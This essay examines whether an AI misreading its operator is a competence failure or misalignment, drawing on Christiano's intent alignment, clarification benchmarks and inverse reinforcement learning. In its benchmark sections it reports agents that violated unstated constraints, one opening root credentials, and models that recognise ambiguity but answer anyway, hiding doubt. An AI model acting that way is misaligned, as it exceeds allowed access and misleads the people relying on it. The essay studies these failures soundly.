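# When an AI misreads its operator: competence failure or misalignment?

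## What intent alignment means and why it counts misreadings as competence failures

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to act as the people who build or use them would wish. Researchers disagree about how broad the term "alignment" should be. Some use it for every problem that must be solved for a powerful AI to lead to a good outcome. Others use it only for what the AI is aiming at, and treat its knowledge and abilities as a separate matter.

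Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at the Alignment Research Center, gave an influential version of the narrow usage. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The operator is the person or people whose wishes the AI should carry out. A more specific name for this property is intent alignment, which Christiano used in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP.

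Christiano's model for such an AI is a human assistant who tries as hard as they can to do what H wants. That assistant will still make mistakes. They may misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment. They may also know too little about the world to foresee a side effect. For example, they might put the good knives in the dishwasher without knowing that the heat loosens the handles. Or they might foresee the damage but not know that H minds. They may even make an error as serious as building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

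None of this makes the assistant less aligned in Christiano's sense, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who knew everything about H would make fewer mistakes but would be no more aligned. A misreading occurs when an AI acts on a mistaken idea of what its operator wants. If the AI was trying to do what the operator wanted, the misreading is a competence failure under Christiano's definition, because it came from a lack of knowledge or ability rather than from what the AI was trying to do.

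Christiano grants that a broader definition would be defensible. He prefers the narrow one because the broader one includes many subproblems that he thinks are much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques.

### Whatever the operator wants, or the thing the operator wants

The definition relies on a distinction that philosophers of language draw between two readings of a sentence such as "Tom wants to marry the prettiest person in the county." On the de re reading ("about the thing"), Tom wants to marry Anna, who happens to be the prettiest person in the county, and he would still want to marry her if someone prettier moved in next door. On the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), Tom wants to marry whoever is the prettiest person in the county, even if he has not met her yet. If he proposes to Anna and then learns that Beth is prettier, he has proposed to the wrong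 woman by his own standard, because the description determines whom he wants to marry.

"A is trying to do what H wants" is ambiguous in the same way. On the de re reading, H wants some particular thing, and A is aiming at that thing. On the de dicto reading, A's goal is "whatever H wants", and A's beliefs about H determine what it does. Christiano intends the de dicto reading. In his example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, and he calls the behaviour aligned.

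The choice between the de re and de dicto readings matters for more than excusing mistakes. Imagine a household robot with a fixed drive to keep kitchens clean, working for someone who wants a clean kitchen. On the de re reading, the robot is trying to do what its operator wants, but only until the operator wants to leave the dishes and go to bed. A robot with the de dicto aim would stop cleaning when it learned of the change. Much of the appeal of intent alignment is that an agent that aims at "whatever H wants" has a reason to treat new information about H as a correction.

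An aligned AI also has a reason to learn more about what H wants. Christiano expects it to decide whether to ask H a question by trying to do what H would want, weighing how much the decision matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying H would find the interruption. An AI that doesn't understand when it may interrupt H will fail to ask some questions it should have asked, and Christiano counts this as an error too.

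However, the de dicto reading, which treats misreadings as honest mistakes, assumes that the AI has the concepts its aim requires. In the marriage example, someone can be in love with Anna without knowing what a county is, but they cannot have the snob's ambition without that concept. Similarly, the clean-kitchen robot needs no concept of an operator, while an AI with the de dicto aim must represent both H and H's wanting.

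### Two ways to divide the work

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later led the writing of Google DeepMind's safety plan, responded to Christiano's post by treating the definition as a way to divide up the task of building AI systems that do what we want. A familiar way to divide it is to define the behaviour we want, for example as a mathematical function that scores outcomes, and then work out how to get that behaviour. Shah called this the definition-optimization decomposition. He read Christiano as proposing a motivation-competence decomposition instead, in which we build an AI that is trying to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

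The two schemes classify misreadings differently. Suppose the designers' scoring function omits something the operator cares about. Under definition-optimization, this is a failure of definition, on which the rest of the work depends. Under motivation-competence, it is a failure of competence if the AI means well and just hasn't learned about what was omitted.

Shah preferred Christiano's split mainly because it puts the major, urgent difficulty into a single subproblem. An AI that tries to do what we want could still make mistakes, but Shah thought those mistakes much less likely to cause something like human extinction. In the older definition-optimization split, both parts can go badly wrong. He also argued that optimizing hard for a slightly wrong definition is likely to produce very bad results, as Goodhart's law predicts, whereas slightly imperfect motivation might do only slight harm.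 Humans also seem to manage motivation already. Shah could imagine a person legitimately trying to help him, but not one who knew how to derive the best behaviour for his goals. He conceded that Christiano's split was imprecise and informal, while the older one could use the mathematics of expected utility.

Shah's argument works well for calling misreadings competence failures when the errors are limited and the AI will correct them as it learns. He offered it as a judgement about what is likely, and it doesn't cover a misreading that persists however much the AI learns. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that the split classes urgent problems as competence problems, and Christiano agreed that a definition is a bad way to set priorities. That concession doesn't refute his classification, but it removes one of the two reasons he had given for it.

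### Later versions of the line

To apply the distinction to real systems, researchers had to define "trying" for a neural network. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its code-writing model Codex, gives a working test. Under this test, a model is intent misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, while being capable both of outputting A and of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. "Capable" includes latent ability, such as a skill that a little fine-tuning would bring out.

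The researchers tried the test on Codex with 158 programming problems. Before each problem they placed three worked examples, which either were correct or had subtle bugs that made the code return a wrong answer without raising an error. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for larger models. Explicitly instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. Codex could evidently do better, and the researchers assumed that light fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction. They therefore concluded that it was misaligned, in that it was continuing the pattern in the prompt instead of helping the user.

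The second condition is the one that bears on misreadings, because a model that cannot tell which of two things the user wants does not meet it. The test therefore does not classify such a model as misaligned. It does not show that the model is aligned either, because the researchers offered their conditions as sufficient for misalignment, not necessary. A model that lacks the concepts to tell A from B falls outside what they set out to measure. Yet they said they studied alignment to catch problems that greater capability will not fix and may make worse, and the test does not rule out that a missing concept is such a problem.

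Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) instead separates misalignment from mistakes by whether the AI knowingly caused harm against its developer's intent. If an AI jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told the AI about the funeral, that is a mistake. The paper attributes mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, so a large part of the remedy is to make the AI more capable.

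So far this resembles Christiano's definition, but Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to cover any reason for the output that is present in the AI or its training data, even one the AI could not put into words. These intrinsic reasons include flawed beliefs, even those that come from inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learning system to one solution when several fit its data. One of their examples is a stock-trading AI whose training rewarded undetected fraud, and which may therefore "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. If that AI is trying to do what its developers want and is only wrong about what that is, it is aligned but incompetent by Christiano's definition, while Shah and colleagues count it as misaligned.

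The line they draw is not sharp. They count it as a mistake when an AI missed sarcasm and recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. Yet no outside circumstance hid the joke, as one had hidden the funeral, and the weakness seems to lie in the model. Still, an honest false belief is no longer enough to clear an AI of misalignment, because the source of the belief matters. An AI that misreads its operator because training gave it odd concepts has a flaw of its own, which better information about the operator might not fix.

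### Concepts that fail to match

Four terms make it possible to say what "odd concepts" means.

A world model is the internal representation an agent uses to predict what will happen. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road is using one to predict that a child may follow it.

An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a world model is built from. In *Ontology identification*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, describes a realistic agent that would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Its ontology includes both, at different levels of detail.

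An ontology mismatch occurs when a concept in one ontology has no obvious counterpart in another. Yudkowsky gives the human example of someone who hears that reality is only atoms and the void, then wonders where there is room for love, or even for people. Their list of atoms could be complete and still not include love.

Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a human concept or goal refers to in an AI's world model. For example, a weather program might predict pressure, humidity and wind at thousands of points on a map. Someone who wants it to warn of storms has to work out which patterns in those numbers represent storms. Yudkowsky's central example is an agent that is told to make diamonds and then discovers that atoms have parts.

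Not knowing a fact and having mismatched concepts can lead to the same bad action, but they need different fixes. If the weather program's designers tell it that fishermen fear storms, the information is true and relevant, but the program can't use it until somebody connects "storm" to the numbers. This can happen even if the program predicts tomorrow's wind better than any meteorologist.

Christiano later worked on this difficulty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, and called the problem central to alignment. ARC identified the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and named ontology identification as a crucial sub-problem. This doesn't contradict the 2018 definition, since a problem can be central to building aligned AI even if not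 every instance of it is a failure of motive. But ARC's view makes it hard to treat concept-matching as an ordinary competence that develops on its own as AI systems improve.

### Two concessions

In the original post, Christiano calls the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". He says that clarifying what the phrase means, and putting it in a form that could guide an AI's behaviour, "is part of the alignment problem", and that without more clarity nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants. Yet in the same post he sets "understanding what humans want" aside as a different problem.

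The two statements fit together if learning what H wants is different from settling what counts as something H wants. Suppose H reaches for another drink at midnight and will regret it at breakfast. An AI could know every fact about both moments and still need a rule for which of them shows what H wants. Supplying that rule is alignment work, and using it to find out whether H wants the drink is competence. But a mismatch between the AI's concepts and human ones may not fit neatly into either category. An AI that sorts human behaviour in its own way may have no concept that matches wanting, as distinct from reaching for things or saying yes when asked.

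Christiano also admits that alignment is difficult to talk about when an AI's capabilities are very low. If an assistant cannot tell who H is or cannot communicate with H, he writes, the question of whether it is aligned with H may be meaningless. For example, it makes little sense to ask whether a program that reads handwritten digits is trying to help anyone.

He ties this to low capability, but Yudkowsky describes how a very capable AI might end up in the same position. An obvious safeguard is to have the AI ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to interpret its goals. However, its definition of "programmers" is part of those same goals and depends on the same world model. If it defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its improved physics contains only quantum fields, it may no longer know where to find the people it should ask. Yudkowsky means the example as a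 possibility, and an AI with a more forgiving definition might handle the change without trouble. But in this example the AI loses its operator because it learned more physics, so "not capable enough yet" is a poor description of what went wrong.

An ontology mismatch can therefore affect an AI in two ways. The AI may know who its operator is and that the operator wants something, but form a false belief about what the operator wants because its concepts divide the world differently from the operator's. Or the mismatch may affect the concepts of "operator" and "wants" themselves, which an AI must have before it can try to do what its operator wants. Christiano's definition counts the false belief as a competence failure. Does it also count the loss of those two concepts as one?

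## An assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges

If any misreading counts as a competence failure, the example in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* does. An assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but she prefers oranges. That false belief is the assistant's only error. Both of them know what apples and oranges are and what it means to prefer one to the other, and the assistant was trying to get her what she wanted. It could have told her what it believed, and she would have understood and corrected it.

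That makes the errand a good standard for harder cases. Four questions bring out what is easy about it:

- Would information about the operator remove the error?
- Can the AI represent what was meant?
- Would more capability alone remove the error?
- Is there a fact that makes the reading wrong?

The most direct way to test whether the assistant bought apples out of ignorance is to tell it that the person it shops for prefers oranges. If ignorance was the cause, it will buy oranges next time. An assistant that takes a commission from the apple seller would still buy apples, and might give a better excuse. If the error continues once the assistant has the relevant facts, something other than ignorance must be causing it.

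One possible cause is a bad motive, as with the commission. Another is that the AI cannot use the fact, so it matters whether the AI can represent what the operator meant. The weather program had that problem with storms, but the fruit assistant does not, because it already has the concept of an orange and could have bought oranges.

A competence failure should go away as an AI comes to know more and do more, without anyone having to change what it aims at. A sharper assistant would have noticed the orange peel in the bin. But if the operator has left no trace of her tastes, even a very clever assistant can't infer them. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget and preferred departure time. Greater capability alone would prevent the mistake with the apples only if capability includes gathering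 evidence, which often means asking.

Finally, it matters whether there is a fact for the AI to be wrong about. The operator does prefer oranges. She would say so if asked, be pleased to get them, and feel the same tomorrow. When those signs conflict, as they did with the midnight drink, studying the person further may not settle what they prefer.

So the errand gets a yes to all four questions, and "competence failure" describes it well.

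### When to ask

An aligned assistant can ask instead of waiting for a correction. Christiano describes this choice only in words, but the calculation is short.

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the operator wants apples. The right fruit is worth 10 to her, the wrong fruit is worth 0, and being asked a question takes away 2. If the assistant buys apples without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks, it is certain to get the right fruit, so the value is 10 − 2 = 8. It therefore asks. Above 80% confidence, it buys apples without asking, because the expected value of doing so is then more than 8. At 90%, for example, it is 9.

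More generally, an assistant with confidence p in its best guess should ask when (1 − p) × V > c, where V is how much better the right result is than the wrong one and c is the value lost by asking. If the stakes rise tenfold, 90% confidence no longer justifies guessing, because guessing yields 90 and asking yields 98. Unreliable answers make asking less worthwhile. If one answer in ten is garbled, asking at the original stakes yields only 9 − 2 = 7, the same as guessing with 70% confidence.

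Dong and colleagues built this rule into agents that run on language models. The agent assigns a probability to each candidate intent. For each possible question, it simulates the answers, calculates how good its best action would be after each one, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of information is how much this average improves on acting immediately, and the agent asks only if that value outweighs the downside of asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

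Sometimes, however, guessing is more considerate than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects the assistant afterwards. Suppose that having to swap the wrong fruit reduces the value to the operator from 10 to 7. Buying apples at 70% confidence then yields an average of 9.1, which beats the 8 from asking. An assistant that follows this policy will misread its operator three times in ten and still be doing the best it can. Some misreadings are therefore not failures of competence in the everyday sense.

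Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat the exchange as an assistance game, a mathematical model in which the user and the assistant share a single reward but only the user knows the intent that determines it. Their method satisfied 56–59% of the hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk", in a benchmark of household cooking tasks. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions.

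An assistant in such a game shares the user's reward, so it cannot be working against the user. It misreads the user because it has not yet learned something or because it reasons imperfectly about what it has learned. Using this model therefore means assuming Christiano's classification from the start, and also assuming that the user's real intent is among those the assistant considers.

### A question with the wrong options

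Suppose now that the operator wants fruit for a guest who is allergic to both apples and oranges, so she has in mind something the guest can safely eat, such as grapes. The assistant still has only its two hypotheses, at 70% and 30%, so it asks "apples or oranges?" If the operator is only half listening and says "oranges", the assistant becomes wrongly certain that she wants oranges.

The calculation cannot detect this. It adds up the value of each action over a list of candidate intents, and an intent missing from the list has a probability of zero. New evidence cannot raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reduce the problem by having a language model propose new hypotheses during the conversation, so a surprising reply can add one. But their assistant judges whether a question is worth asking by simulating replies from the hypotheses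 it already has, so it cannot plan for a reply that none of them predicts.

In practice the operator might well answer "neither, my guest has an allergy". That would keep the assistant from buying the wrong fruit, but only because she volunteered information the assistant hadn't asked for. Dong and colleagues limit their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the computation manageable, so it doesn't prepare for such a reply.

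Christiano allows for mistakes about asking, but his example doesn't cover the allergy case. The AI in his example has a useful question and wrongly decides that asking it isn't worth the interruption. In the allergy case, the assistant interrupts at the right moment and for sound reasons, but its question cannot help. Christiano's general remark that an aligned AI can make errors could be read broadly enough to include this.

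How far it should stretch depends on why the assistant didn't account for the allergy. Most likely the assistant knows about allergies and just didn't think of them. In that case, a brief reminder from the operator would correct the mistake, and a more experienced assistant would have thought of allergies unprompted. All four answers are still yes, so this is a competence failure too.

An assistant with no concept of an allergy is worse off, though perhaps not by much. If it understands "guest", "eat" and "ill", somebody can explain allergies to it in a sentence, as parents do for children. The problem is more serious when an AI lacks the concepts it needs to understand such an explanation. Asking "is there anything else I should know?" would not help, because the AI would still have to understand the reply, and it may not even be able to identify the person it should ask.

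### Whether language models ask

Recent experiments put language models in situations much like the allergy case. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs. One version spelled everything out. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs in total.

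The agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing from their instructions, but in only 4.9% when a constraint was missing. Without the constraint, they finished the job about as often as with full instructions (77.5% vs. 77.0%), but every run that finished violated the missing constraint. With full instructions, 98.7% of runs complied. In one task, an agent opened a packet of root credentials in all three runs without the constraint and in none of the three runs with full instructions.

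Scoring agents against unstated rules is harsh, and it accounts for some of that failure. The gap in how often they asked questions is more informative. An agent without a goal can see that something is missing because it doesn't know what to produce, but a request with a missing constraint looks complete, as "get some fruit" does when the speaker has an allergic guest in mind. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but they estimated the effect of full answers by substituting the results of fully specified runs. By that estimate, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

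Asking more questions would not be enough if they were the wrong ones. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. The agent received a request and some incomplete records. A simulated operator, modelled on 79 sessions with human participants, had the missing facts, for instance that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00. A solver calculated which facts changed the best plan. The researchers paired many of these with similar facts that did not change it, such as a return time for vehicle 2.

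Across four models, 58–98% of first plans were unworkable when the agents had to ask for the facts, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts at the start. Three of the models asked questions regularly. They learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't, so their questions only slightly favored the relevant ones. GPT-6.1 Sol made the best first plans of the four, but on a group of 17 larger tasks it asked about 11 questions per task and learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

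The operator in this experiment answered only questions about a specific object. The agent learned nothing by asking "Any other constraints?" but got the deadline by asking "when does vehicle 1 have to be back?" A real dispatcher would probably be more forthcoming, but under this rule each hidden fact is something like the allergy, because the agent has to suspect a deadline before it can ask about one. The agent knows what a deadline is, and most of its plans are workable once it has the facts. These failures look like the fruit errand on a larger scale and can reasonably be called competence failures.

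It is less clear that capability alone would remove them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at the higher settings for reasoning effort. They think the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer, not into considering whether to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested models on *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a set of coding and database tasks with information removed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks with full information and 39% when it had to decide what to ask. Training can help, however. When they rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions, it became better at asking and at finishing tasks, and the gains carried over between coding and databases.

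*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports a result that fits the competence label less well. Su and Cardie tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models recognised roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when Su and Cardie asked the questions directly, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. They suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful, so models learn not to show their doubts.

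The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their judgement was rough. But if a model recognises that a request is ambiguous, could ask, and answers anyway when the user would have preferred a question, OpenAI's test for Codex would class that as misalignment. An assistant that never thought of the allergy lacks knowledge, but if it thought of the allergy and kept quiet because training had rewarded silence, the fault is in what it is trying to do.

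### Why the distinction is worth keeping

The case for Christiano's classification is strong for the plain fruit errand. The assistant serves its operator better as it learns more about her, so each bag of apples she sends back makes the next errand more likely to succeed. The same knowledge could make an AI that was working against her more dangerous, because if it knew what she checks, it would know what to hide. In the AXRP (2021) interview, Christiano's stereotypical bad case is an AI that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing. Teaching that AI more about human flourishing would not make the AI value it. This difference in the effect of knowledge is a good reason to have different words for an honest mistake and hostility.

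Honest mistakes are also easier to correct. In another essay, *Corrigibility*, Christiano says he would like AI systems that help him work out whether he built the right AI and correct any mistakes he made. He argues that an AI that acts on its operator's short-term preferences can have this property without special machinery, because one of those preferences is to be able to correct it. The fruit assistant would keep the receipt even though it misjudged the operator's taste in fruit, because it is much easier to learn that people like to be able to return things. It also has no reason to hide the apples, so the operator will see them and point out the mistake.

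The argument is weakest where nobody can undo the mistake. If a guest has an allergic reaction to the apples, the operator can't fix it by exchanging them. A careful assistant would check with her before doing anything irreversible. But every action has some irreversible effect, so the assistant has to know which effects matter to her. An assistant that understands allergies may pause before buying fruit for a stranger, while one without that concept would assume the purchase is harmless and that she can always correct it later.

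## An observer misjudges Alice's preferences because her picture of the city differs

The fruit assistant could ask its operator what she wanted. Many AI systems instead have to infer what people want from their behavior, which depends on what they believe as well as what they want. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the observer is wrong about what a person believes.

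In their example, Alice is crossing a city to get coffee. She would much rather go to a small bakery that sells her favourite pastry than to a fast food place where she would have to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food place. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes Alice does too, concludes that she prefers fast food.

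### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. This is useful when nobody can write the reward function down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest application they know of, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

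The method describes Alice's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (the places where she can be), a set of actions (the steps she can take), a transition function T that gives the probability of ending up in each place after each step, and a reward function R. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The observer knows everything except R. It sees Alice's path, written ζ, and applies Bayes' rule to each candidate reward function:

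P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

P(R) is how probable the observer thought R was before watching. P(ζ | R) is how probable the path would be if R were Alice's real reward function, and P(ζ) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer works out how someone with that reward function would plan, then multiplies together the probabilities of the steps that Alice took:

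P(ζ | R) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; R, T)

The policy π gives the probability of action a in state s for a planner who wants R and knows the city works as T describes. Most versions include some noise, so the planner usually picks the best option but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when more is at stake. If one shop is worth 3 units more to Alice than the other, and the noise parameter is 1, then under the standard formula she chooses the better shop with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

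Suppose the observer watches three trips and treats each as a single choice. On two, the bakery is in the closed courtyard, and Alice goes for fast food. On the third, in another district, a similar bakery is on the open street, and she goes to the bakery. If Alice prefers bakeries, the probability of these three choices is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.002. If she prefers fast food, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045. An observer who started out thinking both preferences equally likely is now 95% sure that Alice prefers fast food.

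### Adding Alice's picture of the city

The weak point is T, because Alice planned with one map and the observer interpreted her plan with another. Rane and colleagues call her simplified picture of the task a construal, a term from research on human planning. According to *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), people plan with a representation that leaves out what they don't need, and this account predicted which obstacles in a maze they would notice and remember. A more detailed construal leads to better plans but takes more effort. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) measures that effort by the number of objects in the construal. A driver who pictures only the car she is overtaking may hit another one in the passing lane, so including the second car is worth the effort.

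Alice's construal has no unlocked doors in it. The joint inference treats her construal as a second unknown, alongside her preferences. With C for the transition function that she has in mind, the two formulas become:

P(R, C | ζ) = P(ζ | R, C) × P(R, C) / P(ζ)

P(ζ | R, C) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; R, C)

The observer now has four hypotheses for the same three trips, and we assume it starts by treating them as equally likely. If Alice does not know about the doors, she thinks she can't get to the courtyard bakery, so she will go for fast food whatever she prefers.

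| Alice prefers | Knows about the doors | Probability of the three choices | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.950 | 90.7% |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.050 | 4.8% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 4.3% |
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 | 0.2% |

The observer is now 91% sure that Alice prefers the bakery. Most of the evidence comes from Alice's trip to the open street, because her courtyard trips aren't evidence of her tastes if she doesn't know about the doors.

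An observer who, like Alice, believed that the buildings were locked would have got this right too. It would have learned nothing from the courtyard trips and would have been 95% sure that she prefers the bakery. The observer with the accurate map goes wrong because it doesn't allow for knowing more about the city than Alice does.

### How large the loss can be

To put a limit on the damage, Rane and colleagues borrow a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. The theorem concerns a learner whose teacher acts in an environment that works differently, such as an autonomous car that learns from someone driving a different model of car. Rane and colleagues put Alice's construal in the place of the teacher's environment:

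|V(joint) − V(reward-only)| ≤ γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × d

Each V term is the total discounted reward, by Alice's real reward function, that an assistant would collect with the policy it learned by one of the two methods. Rmax is the largest reward, in absolute value, that a single step can bring. To find the mismatch d, we add up, for each state and action, the absolute differences between the probabilities that the maps T and C give to each next place. The largest of these sums is d.

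If γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and d = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.02 = 1.8. A mismatch of d = 0.02 would arise if a door always opens but Alice thinks it sticks one time in a hundred. With rewards between −1 and 1, the discounted total lies between −10 and 10. No two policies can therefore differ by more than 20, which makes a loss of 1.8 moderate.

The limit rises steeply when the assistant plans further ahead. With γ = 0.99, the same small mismatch allows a gap of up to 198 out of a possible 200.

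Alice's own mistake is also far bigger than 0.02. She thinks a step towards the door will leave her where she is, when it would actually take her inside. The two maps put all their probability on different places, so d is 2, its maximum. At γ = 0.9 the formula gives 180, nine times the largest gap that could occur. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any possible loss for Alice, though an upper limit also can't show that she would lose anything.

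### Three grids and a hundred people

To see whether the loss occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues turned the city into grid puzzles. Each grid had a starting point, a pink goal, a yellow goal and several solid blocks, each three squares by three. Some squares in the blocks were notches, shown in lighter blue, which a traveller could walk through like an unlocked building. Each simulated traveller either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either the pink goal or the yellow one. These four scenarios on three grids made twelve paths.

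In the hardest scenario, the traveller preferred pink but did not understand the notches. She could reach the pink goal in one grid and settled for yellow in the other two. The reward-only learner confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred pink. When the traveller understood the notches, the two learners did about equally well.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each traveller had realised that the notches were passable, and whether she preferred pink to yellow. When the traveller understood the notches and preferred pink, 99% of the participants identified her preference. In both scenarios where she preferred yellow, 98% did. The hardest scenario was the one where she preferred pink but didn't realise that the notches were passable. There, 70% identified her preference, which is well above chance, but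 the other 30 people made the same mistake as the reward-only learner. The participants' judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and at 0.757 with the reward-only learner's, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios, and the hardest one probably accounts for most of the difference.

The instructions told participants that some travellers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal could therefore seem out of reach. The researchers also wrote the possible construals into the joint learner's program. The experiment shows that an observer given the right alternatives can choose between them. Thinking of the alternatives is harder, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features, so a hard-coded list like theirs would not be enough.

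### Does "competence" fit?

If an assistant used the reward-only estimate to order Alice's breakfast, it would bring her the wrong coffee while trying to get her what she wants. There is a good case for calling this a competence failure, because Alice prefers the bakery and the assistant has a false belief about her preference. Adding one variable to its model would correct that belief without changing the assistant's goal. An assistant with a general understanding of how people come to be mistaken might add the variable itself.

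An observer can also learn what people believe. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) presents an algorithm that first watches people do tasks with known goals to learn how they think the world works, then uses this to infer their goals in new tasks. In a game, the beliefs it inferred explained players' actions better than the real rules of motion did, so the algorithm could help players do what they were trying to do.

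More evidence reduces ordinary ignorance, but it makes the reward-only observer surer of its error, which counts against calling that error a competence failure. If Alice's three trips repeat in the same proportions, the reward-only observer goes from 95% to 99.7% sure that she prefers fast food, while the joint observer goes from 91% to 99.5% sure that she prefers the bakery. Telling the reward-only observer that Alice doesn't know about the door doesn't help either, because none of its variables represents what Alice knows. So unless somebody rebuilds its model, the reward-only observer does badly on two questions that the fruit errand passed easily: whether information about the operator would remove the error, and whether more capability would.

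The observer is also unlikely to notice its mistake. As with the guest's allergy, the true explanation is missing from the list of hypotheses, and Bayes' rule can't reveal that. A separate test of fit might detect the problem, since someone who prefers fast food should choose the bakery one time in twenty, and Alice chose it one time in three. But if the observer only ever sees her near the courtyard, the wrong hypothesis predicts her choices very well. Discussing inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans warn that a model can accurately predict everything observed and still be wrong about the hidden variables it was meant to find.

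A model that includes construals may still be wrong in other ways. Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the real relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any of the models in use. For example, earlier methods assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning. If Alice finds the door next week and starts going to the bakery, an observer who assumes her way of acting is fixed could not explain the change.

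Which label is right depends, I think one has to say, on what the formula is for.

An assistant might use the formula's output as evidence of what Alice wants. If Alice then tells the assistant that she would rather have gone to the bakery, it has a reason to distrust the formula, and the misreading is a competence failure in Christiano's sense. But a designer could also build an assistant whose goal is to maximise whatever reward function the formula returns. That assistant makes no mistake by its own standard when it brings Alice fast food coffee. The flaw is in its goal, because the reward function that would explain her steps if she knew the whole map is different from what she wants.

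### What behaviour leaves open

A cleverer observer might try to learn Alice's beliefs, habits and preferences together just by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work without further assumptions.

They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. They then give the observer the best possible evidence, the person's whole policy, so it can predict what she will do in every situation. Even so, every reward function remains possible, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the observed policy.

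The usual way to choose among so many possible explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Some absurd explanations score very well by that measure. One is that Alice wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that her only wish at each moment is to do exactly what she is doing. A third is that her preferences and her planning are both the reverse of what they seem, so that she hates the bakery above all else and reliably picks whatever she expects to serve her worst. This third explanation predicts the same walks as the sensible one and is barely longer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation must be longer than the first two because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes.

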